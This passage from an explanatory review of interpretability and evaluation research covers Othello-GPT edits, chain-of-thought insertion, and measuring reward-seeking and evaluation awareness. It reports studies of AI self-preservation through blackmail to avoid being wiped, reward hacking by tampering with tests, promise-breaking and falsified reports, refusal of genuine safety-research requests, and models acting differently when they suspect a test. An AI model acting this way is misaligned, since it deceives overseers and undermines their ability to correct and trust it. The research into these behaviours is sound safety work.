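3. Repeat the adjustment in each later layer, and let the model predict the next move.
4. Take as many of its top predictions as there are legal moves on the edited board, and count the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included.

A legal game could reach the edited board for 1,000 of the edits, but not for another 1,000. The baseline is the number of errors when the model's original predictions are scored against the edited board.

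| Edited board | Average errors, baseline | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move in the list replaces a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.06 errors therefore means about one wrong move per 33 boards.

Successful edits towards unreachable boards are stronger evidence than successful edits towards reachable ones. An edit towards a reachable board might put the model into an internal state that was common in training, and the model could then repeat the moves that usually followed. No game leads to an unreachable board, so there were no such moves to repeat. The most likely explanation is that the model works out legal moves from its internal board.

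Correct answers would also be hard to explain as artefacts. Agents that did badly with a false score in Amidar or a frozen paddle in Pong might have been relying on the altered cue or merely confused by it. For Othello-GPT, the rules gave a specific list of legal moves for each edited board, and a confused model would be very unlikely to produce that list. But if the model had failed on the impossible boards, its failure would have been as ambiguous as the game agents' failures.

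The method also avoids a weakness of Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction, which they found by training it for its effect on the output. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations only to change the probe's prediction, so they didn't directly select edits that produced the right moves.

However, Li and colleagues overstate how strange the boards were in describing them as far from anything in training. Each edit changed a single disc. Whether a move is legal depends on the lines of discs through one square, and most of those lines could look ordinary even on an impossible board. The model might perform much worse on a board full of unfamiliar patterns.

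Li and colleagues also had to edit several layers, because the next layer could restore the original disc after a single edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that the model builds its board gradually over many layers while already using it to choose moves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model uses an internal board, but it doesn't show that the board is in any one layer.

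### Later work on Othello-GPT

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe could read Othello-GPT's board with over 99% accuracy if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the neurons that turn this board into legal moves. Short logical rules were a good description of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. To test the rules, the researchers chose two patterns of discs that could each make the same move legal. They then zeroed the neurons linked to the first pattern.

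For squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern and 0.8% of positions with the second. Setting neurons to zero can create a strange state, but Singh and colleagues did this in both groups, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the tenfold difference. In most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, which suggests the model also has other ways of finding legal moves.

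*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) repeated the comparison between possible and impossible boards with several editing methods. It used an exhaustive search to determine which boards a game could reach. In standard Othello, every method worked about equally well on both kinds, which supports Li and colleagues' result.

By contrast, many edits that changed the colour of one disc failed in two versions of Othello in which discs never change colour. In these versions, the number of moves determines how many discs of each colour are on the board, so changing one disc's colour always creates an impossible board. The researchers then changed one black and one white disc together, which keeps the totals right. In one version, one editing method worked on the reachable boards about as well as in standard Othello, while two other methods failed. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove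 that a model lacks an internal board, because the failure may result from an impossible target or from the editing method.

### Certifying claims about interventions

Researchers usually report the result of such tests as a single score, often after checking it several times. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that they first state which inputs and interventions the score covers, then calculate a range for the true average that remains valid however often they check the result and whenever they stop. They may also test likely failures more heavily, provided they weight the results so that the average still describes the original set of interventions.

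Asiaee tested this on simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. Each test replaced some activations with their values from another image and checked whether the simplified and original networks still gave the same answer. When each activation had a 10% chance of being replaced, the best simplified version agreed with the original in 99% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At a 50% chance, the same version agreed in only 69% of tests, and none of the simplified versions reached 90%.

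A claim that a simplified network is "faithful" therefore needs to specify the interventions. The certificate doesn't explain the drop from 99% to 69%. The simplified version may leave out something the original network normally uses, or the two may differ only in how they respond to mixtures that no image would produce.

Asiaee states that the method accurately estimates a chosen score but can't determine whether that score captures the network's real mechanism. With enough runs, a tester could certify that the effect of Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction lies within a narrow range without knowing whether the model ever uses that direction.

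## Inserting sentences into a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, so a tester can edit this text without editing any activations. The model produces the text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different reasoning and different answers.

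Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer would change when they cut its written reasoning short, paraphrased parts of it, or inserted mistakes written by another language model. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer after cuts and inserted mistakes. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that the results varied widely and that larger models tended to be less faithful, meaning their answers depended less on what they had written.

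If a mistake inserted into the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may not have needed the reasoning, or it may have found the mistake and corrected it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models, using problems that all nine could solve. The models usually recovered, even from false facts and random characters, often after writing something like "wait". Paraphrasing the reasoning was meant to be harmless, but it made these expressions of doubt rarer and lowered accuracy.

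Task difficulty also matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one reasoning step, deleted the steps after it and had three fairly small models continue. The models tended to ignore the altered step on tasks that were easy for them and to follow it on hard ones. This may partly explain why larger models seemed less faithful, since the same task is easier for them.

### A staged case of blackmail

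*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. It is 4:53 p.m., and the emails reveal that the technology chief, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, and their reasoning may include statements such as "My primary goal is survival." Macar and colleagues wanted to know whether these statements help cause the blackmail.

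They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models: two Qwen models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model modified by Nvidia. For each sentence, they had the model write 100 new continuations from the point just before it, a method called *resampling*. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, ranging from acceptance of the wipe to explicit blackmail.

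The importance of a sentence S is the difference between the outcomes with and without it:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(outcome | S replaced by something different) ‖ p(outcome | S kept)]

A replacement counts as different if a program that compares meanings rates its similarity to S below the median. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities P is from another set Q:

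D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a))

The sum runs over all the outcomes a, and the result is 0 if P and Q are identical.

A model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, so deleting it once may achieve little. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured *resilience*. They resampled and looked for the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the two were similar enough, they resampled again from the new sentence, and so on until the idea was gone. The resilience score is the number of rounds that the idea survived. A stricter measure of importance then uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

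importance++(S) = D_KL[p(outcome | nothing like S from that point on) ‖ p(outcome | S kept)]

### Statements about survival

Statements about survival had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly one to four rounds, and their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the chance of blackmail is 50% with a sentence and 52% without it, the KL divergence is about 0.001 using natural logarithms. If the chance without the sentence is 54%, the divergence is about 0.003. Macar and colleagues don't state which logarithm they used, but base 2 would make the corresponding changes slightly smaller.

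Planning sentences had higher importance++, but the measure favours them. Selecting continuations that never mention threatening Kyle almost guarantees a difference in blackmail rates, because such continuations are unlikely to end in blackmail. The same kind of selection should, if anything, exaggerate the importance of survival statements, which makes their low score more convincing.

The scores are surprisingly low, though. Two sets of 100 continuations would differ by about 0.01 nats on average by chance alone if each continuation had a 50% chance of blackmail. The scores may be low because blackmail was already nearly certain at many of the points tested. All the original reasoning led to blackmail, and a single sentence may not matter much once a model has settled on a plan.

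Macar and colleagues also inserted survival statements into the reasoning and again found almost no effect on blackmail. These *sentences* therefore probably contribute little in this scenario. The conference abstract of *Thought Branches* concludes that they are not a meaningful driver of blackmail.

Whether the model acts to preserve itself is a separate question. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the model could respond to those without stating a goal, much as the commuter stops for either cue. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation. A tester could examine the motive by removing the planned wipe from the emails and leaving the affair.

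### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that contained doubts, ethical concerns, possible consequences, pauses, questions or alternatives. They call an insertion *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. Their off-policy sentences were handwritten, or copied from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

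The off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing blackmail by up to 100% for some targets. The pattern was similar in a whistleblowing scenario and when the researchers inserted sentences at random points in the blackmail reasoning.

The gap was smaller in the text just around each inserted sentence. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 after it, and classified whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

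| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

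In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the plan almost as often as resampled ones. So the model can't have ignored most of them, even though they hardly changed how often it ended in blackmail. One reason for this small effect on blackmail may be that a vague sentence can push the plan in any direction. In one example, the model was thinking about Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" It then considered reporting the affair to get Kyle removed, which counts as a plan shift but is no less aggressive towards him.

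### The same sentence has the same effect

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to error correction. They suggest that a model ignores or overwrites text it wouldn't have written, treating it as "not me" or "not relevant".

But a language model has no separate record of who wrote a sentence. Its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, and any activations it has stored were calculated from that text. Suppose that resampling produces "However, that's speculative", and a tester types the same words at the same point. As long as the software splits them into the same tokens, the model is in the same state and every continuation has the same probability as before. In Pearl's notation, for a sentence s:

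p(outcome | text so far, model writes s) = p(outcome | text so far, do(s))

The two probabilities differed for the commuter because the light normally controlled the front car. In a language model's reasoning, the text so far fixes the probability of each possible next sentence, and one is drawn at random. Nothing else affects both which sentence is drawn and what follows it. Resampling is therefore a fair experiment on a particular sentence's effect, but so is typing that sentence in.

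The difference between the two groups must then come from which sentences they contain and where those sentences go. The published examples differ in content as well as style. For a pause, the handwritten example is "Wait, let me think about this more carefully," while the resampled one is "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess," which gives Alex something to do instead of blackmail. To introduce an alternative, the handwritten example mentions only "a different approach", while the resampled one mentions the board. The resampled "However, that's speculative" rejects the specific idea before it, that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to anything.

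"Insert a doubt" is therefore an ambiguous intervention. The filter checks that a resampled sentence is close to the intended meaning, but it doesn't remove everything else the sentence expresses. When a resampled "pause" prevents blackmail, the cause may be the pause itself or the suggestion to ask for a delay. The resampled sentences may also come mainly from points where the model was already close to changing course, since there has to be a suitable candidate to select.

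Other results from the same study count against the "not me" explanation. Sentences that the same model wrote in a different context worked no better than handwritten ones, so the model's own style wasn't enough. Insertions that an AI agent composed using the model's token probabilities were also less effective than resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than the raw probability of the tokens, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that the resampled sentences had more useful content.

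On mathematics problems, the local pattern reversed. Resampled sentences had no effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, and shifted the plan less often. If models generally ignored text they wouldn't have generated, the handwritten sentences should have had no effect more often than the resampled ones.

To test directly whether content or wording matters, a tester could write two versions of each resampled sentence by hand, one that rewords it but keeps its specific suggestion and one that only expresses doubt. If the reworded version works as well as the original and the bare doubt doesn't, the suggestion explains the effect. If both fail, the exact wording matters.

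### Whether models recognise inserted text

Models can sometimes detect from a text alone that they probably didn't write it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was more certain of the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. This seems to be partly because surprising tokens make a model less certain about what comes next. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model is in an "unfamiliar state" when somebody else has begun its answer. A sentence that a person writes and inserts into a model's reasoning might also make the model less certain of the next token if the wording is unusual, but that doesn't mean the model will ignore the sentence.

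Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured separately whether models recognise inserted text and whether they resist it. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then inserted reasoning in favour of the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted view in 48.6% of cases. When asked afterwards whether somebody had inserted text, it answered with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

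Recognition and resistance were barely correlated (0.08) across models and types of insertion. When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning in its own style, Anthropic's models recognised it more often, but their resistance showed little consistent change. Resistance depended most on whether the inserted text argued against the model's usual preference. This suggests another explanation for the blackmail results, that a model may return to its previous course because the rest of the text favours it, whether or not the inserted sentence looks foreign.

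### Longer passages

Longer passages of off-policy text can have large effects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt for one decision with the beginning of the reasoning that had led to a different action in another decision. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that fitted the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that fitted the prompt. This held even when the passage was only about the first tenth of the original reasoning.

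Macar and colleagues used transplants to study hints that a model follows without mentioning them. They told a 14-billion-parameter model that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that reached this answer but never mentioned the professor. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first part of that reasoning. The more of the reasoning they transplanted, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged" reasoning, because the hint biases many small choices along the way.

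*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a follow-up on a personal website, gave the same passages to two smaller models. The full passage raised the share of hinted answers from 29% to 93% in one model and from 31% to 77% in the other. Both models also followed transplanted reasoning that led to the right answer. The second model sometimes resisted, but mostly when the passage disagreed with the answer it already tended to give. A passage may state its conclusion by the end, so the 93% and 77% figures partly measure copying. Even so, the small effects in the blackmail study don't hold for all text from elsewhere. Those effects came from single, often vague sentences in reasoning that was already leading to blackmail.

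Resampling can also be used without inserting text the model didn't write. Macar and colleagues gave the hiring prompts from Karvonen and Marks to a small Qwen model and used resampling to estimate how each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised it by up to 7.5 percentage points. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview, with a correlation of 0.25. In a separate regression, the sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average. This figure probably overstates how much the reasoning contributed to the bias, because some of those sentences may only state a decision the model had already reached.

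### When an edit changes how the model reasons

A false step can make a model use its reasoning differently. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in stages. When the reasoning reached "511 + 30 =", for example, they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641. The model followed such changes 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step, and 21.1% of the time for the step they studied most closely.

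This could mean that the model hardly uses that step, or that it stops using it once a number looks wrong. To find out which, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other problems, then forced the model to use those patterns on the altered sums. Attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones.

| Attention pattern | Followed the altered number |
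|---|---|
| Model free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from other altered problems | 14.7% |
| Copied from unaltered problems | 73.3% |

Patterns copied from altered problems did not make the model follow the altered number, so copying a pattern was not enough by itself. The edit seems to have shifted the model's attention away from the step, so the 21.1% probably understates how much the model ordinarily relies on that step. The 73.3% doesn't cleanly measure ordinary reliance either, because the model was combining an altered sum with attention from a different problem, a combination no input would produce.

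Resampling helps little here because the model would rarely write a wrong sum for a tester to select. The tester could instead change the question so that 611 is correct. The model would then have no error to detect, but it could get the new total from the question without using the written step. The question and the step also agree in ordinary runs, as the light and the front car do on the commute.

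## Giving a language model false beliefs about its grader

What a model's developers want and what its grader rewards also coincide in most ordinary runs. The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's output during training by reward, for instance by running the code it writes. When the two coincide, a model that tries to do what its developers want behaves just like one that tries to do what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning a high reward doesn't make a model reward-seeking. The CoinRun agent earned a high reward by going right, but nothing suggests that it had any notion of a grader.

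A reward-seeking model may behave well only where it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. To find out, a tester needs to see how the model acts when it believes that its grader rewards something different from what its developers want. Here, a model "believes" something if it answers questions and acts as if it were true.

### Why telling the model can fail

The simplest method is to state the conflict in the prompt. For example, a tester could write that the grader rewards building Python lists with list comprehensions, while the user prefers for-loops. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI see two problems. The model may not believe the statement, since such claims are false and often odd. It may also take the statement for a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

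The researchers give three examples. One model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. A tester who saw only the choice would count it as evidence against reward-seeking, although the model's stated reason was reward. Another model took the grader's stated preference for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

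Making a model believe that its grader prefers comprehensions is an ambiguous intervention, because a model that has read this claim in a prompt may behave quite differently from one that has learned it as a fact.

### Teaching opposite beliefs to two copies

Højmark and colleagues teach the belief through further training:

1. Choose two alternatives, such as comprehensions and loops, and two authorities, such as the grader and the users.
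2. Have a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, about a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the users prefer loops.
3. Train one copy of the model under test to predict the text of these documents.
4. Train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

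For most models, the researchers trained each copy on 9,200 documents, about 20 million tokens. The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never how an AI system responds, because a model could simply imitate that behaviour. The researchers also used two other matters of style, the type of quotation mark and the way of handling errors. The other authorities were OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law, which they expected to matter least.

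An earlier version of the method taught the model about only one authority, and it failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Documents that give users the opposite preference are meant to block this inference.

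If R is how often a copy uses style f, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority, the result is the gap

R(G prefers f, D prefers the alternative) − R(G prefers the alternative, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers first convert each rate R to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

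The gap measures the grader's influence relative to the opposing authority's. If the grader's preference raises or lowers the log-odds by g, and the opposing authority's does so by d, the log-odds move by g − d in one copy and by d − g in the other, so the gap is 2(g − d). A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, and so does one that gives them equal weight.

### Tests on models with known aims

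To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour when the users wanted the opposite style.

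Højmark and colleagues then averaged the results over the three matters of style and tried three other kinds of coding task. The results were right for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on all three kinds of task. They attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and, they say, the user version had learned its aim least well.

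The evidence for that last point is mixed. When asked directly whom it served, the user version named users in 82% of answers, while the grader and leadership versions named their own authorities in 99% and 94%. But in 54 workplace tasks where the authorities' requests conflicted, the user version did what users wanted 72% of the time, slightly more often than the other two followed their own authorities (67% and 70%). So the method may have missed an aim the model had.

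Two models trained by another organisation, Redwood Research, provided a further check. They had learned to earn reward on programming tasks by tampering with the tests of their code, a form of cheating called *reward hacking*. For comprehensions on the short tasks, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

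The invented documents never mentioned these ways of cheating, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than a few tricks. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more reward-seeking than Kimi. Kimi's small gap is harder to interpret because the documents described an OpenAI grader, which may be irrelevant to Kimi.

### A promise to a supervisor

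Højmark and colleagues then tested *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved partway through training, from a stage that rewarded capability and came before any safety training. Over four checkpoints, the average gap between the grader and each other authority grew. By the formula above, this could mean that the grader gained influence or that the other authorities lost it. The first explanation is simpler, because the gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase in the gap was clear on two of the four main kinds of task and uncertain on the others.

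They also ran a version that tested honesty instead of style. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but the supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use it. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 runs behind each rate, and the log-odds gaps calculated from those rates.

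| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The same pattern appeared in a scenario about falsifying regulatory reports, where the gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The early checkpoint shows why the comparison needs two copies. Before the extra training, it broke its promise much more often than either copy did afterwards. A tester who used only the documents in which the grader rewards completion would have seen promise-breaking fall to 40%, and might have concluded that the model becomes more honest when it believes dishonesty is rewarded. With only the other documents, the tester would have attributed the whole fall to the belief that the grader rewards honesty, although much of it also happened under the opposite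 belief.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent to the model because they discuss it at length. Comparing the copies largely cancels this effect and any others the two kinds of training share.

The late checkpoint already broke its promises at a rate close to 87% before the extra training, so the documents didn't turn an honest model into a dishonest one. It mostly stopped breaking them when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps it had assumed that its grader rewarded only finished tasks. The result is good evidence that this checkpoint's honesty depends on its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

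### What the comparison can't remove

The comparison doesn't cancel effects that differ between the two copies or the two authorities, such as uneven belief. When the researchers asked the leadership version of gpt-oss-120b what EU law preferred, it gave the answer from the documents only 27% of the time. Further tests suggested that the model had usually learned the fact but tended to name its favourite authority anyway. Models also recalled the documents less reliably in complicated tasks than in direct questions.

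A model that remembers only the grader's preference isn't choosing between two authorities. In one published example, the late o3 checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones. Its use of single quotes could therefore come from the inference that the second authority was supposed to block. A gap near zero could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it hasn't learned the belief. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

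Another problem is that the extra training produces a new model, as retraining classifiers on masked photographs did for Hooker and colleagues. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the models broadly before and after. Their results show at least one side effect. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b followed their own authorities in 67% to 72% of conflicts before training on the documents, and in 37% to 46% afterwards. Each still favoured its own authority about three times as often as either alternative, so the training had weakened the aim being measured without replacing it.

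The documents about one authority may also be more convincing than those about another. The researchers matched them closely in length and structure, and argue that any remaining flaw can't explain a change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint got the same documents. But that is true only if the flaw affects every checkpoint equally, and a model with more experience of graders might find documents about graders more believable. The researchers examined several explanations of this kind, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and found none that adequately explained the rise.

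Chance is a smaller worry. In five repeats of one setting with a smaller model, the final rates differed by at most 4 points, although the repeats shared most of their documents. A gap of 78 points is far too big to come from variation like that. But all the o3 checkpoints came from a single training run, and another run might have gone differently.

### How often models recognise a test

Teaching the model the belief beforehand keeps the grader's preference out of the prompt, but the task can still look like a test. In another published example, the late o3 checkpoint considered whether the promise was a test of honesty, concluded that it wasn't, and broke the promise.

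Researchers call a model's recognition of tests *evaluation awareness*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying that it is a test and from acting on that recognition. A model can do each of these to a different degree, so how often models mention tests is only a rough guide to how often they recognise them or act on that recognition.

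Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute tested directly whether models can recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they simulated a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, using tasks similar to those in records of the institute's staff working with a real assistant, Claude Code. They then showed models one real record and one simulated record and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

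The models did much better when the simulated task gave an AI system a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues distinguish the *environment*, such as the tools' responses, from the *task*. They had made the environment convincing, but the models' explanations often mentioned the task's high stakes, which are rare in ordinary coding work.

In the sabotage scenarios, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. A mention could be a passing remark, and the models often still treated the situation as real. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage only when confident that nobody would notice.

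They also argue that when a task makes the model suspicious, its behaviour in the test may still be representative if the same task would make it equally suspicious in real use. Sonnet 4.5's frequent refusals to help with safety research in the scenarios carried over to real work, where it twice refused genuine requests from the researchers.

How often models voice suspicion varies greatly with the task. On ordinary questions about preferences, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. On MASK, a test of honesty, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of suspicion in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

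Training can make a model more likely to voice suspicion that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that o3 voiced this suspicion in 2% of alignment tests at the start of its capability training and 20.6% at the end. Newer models don't always voice it more often, however. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found a rate of 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% in a checkpoint of GPT-5.5.

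In the scenario about falsified reports, o3's reasoning mentioned oversight and rewards in 54.9% of runs at the end of capability training and in 2.7% of runs in the released model. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the released model acts well for the right reasons or has only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight and rewards.

Developers therefore also look at models' internal activity. They report the results in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, a judge concluded from internal readings that awareness of the test had shaped something the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that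 the card gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it changed for better or worse.

### What recognition does to behaviour

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card with a similar result. Suppressing one internal pattern linked to testing moderately increased misbehaviour. Suppressing random patterns had much less effect, but so did suppressing other patterns linked to testing, so the effect of reducing a model's awareness of the test depends on which pattern is suppressed.

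*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work, by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing such statements in the reasoning of open models barely changed their answers. Editing the statement may leave whatever prompted it in place, as with sentences about survival in the blackmail scenario.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) may explain some of the disagreement. It compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did *worse* in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

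Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the situation was a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose of the test improved the results substantially, and naming a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. This resembles the result for the late o3 checkpoint, whose honesty depended on which behaviour it believed would earn reward.

Two other studies did find that a short notice had an effect. In *Value Leakage* (2026), most models became much less biased when told in the prompt that it was part of an evaluation designed to test their behaviour. *Value Leakage* argues that the models hadn't already assumed this without saying so, because then the notice would have changed nothing. This is reasonable evidence that they hadn't firmly assumed they were being tested, but a model might have been unsure, or might have guessed a different purpose.

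peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a similar notice on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the notice and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

Both notices told the model that it was being tested and that the test concerned its behaviour. They may have reduced cheating by suggesting a purpose, as in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. A tester could check this by telling Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measures how fast the code runs. If cheating fell just as far, being told about a test would be enough to explain the change. If it fell less, the stated purpose would probably be the reason.

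### Realistic to people or to the model

Researchers often check their scenarios by asking people whether they seem realistic. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had people with specialist experience of AI rate 100 of their 904 scenarios, with five ratings for each. "Overall realism" averaged 4.10 out of 5, but this figure includes ratings of how clear and important the scenarios were and how well they tested the intended behaviour. The two ratings closest to realism were lower, at 3.86 for how likely the situation was in real use and 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt.

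*SchemeArena* (2026) had a language model rate 200 scenarios and people rate 40 on whether the task was possible with the tools provided and whether the situation matched real practice. These checks are sensible, since an impossible task could cause failures unrelated to a model's aims. But they don't measure whether the model under test suspects that the scenario is artificial, and the rating model may not notice the same clues as the tested one.

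A real scenario can also look staged to a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes tests that start from past conversations with users, with identifying details removed. According to a reply in the paper's online discussion, models mention tests when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, both in real use and in the simulation. The reply adds that such mentions were rarer in the simulation when it didn't include simulated tools. Removing every cause of suspicion could therefore make a test less like real use.

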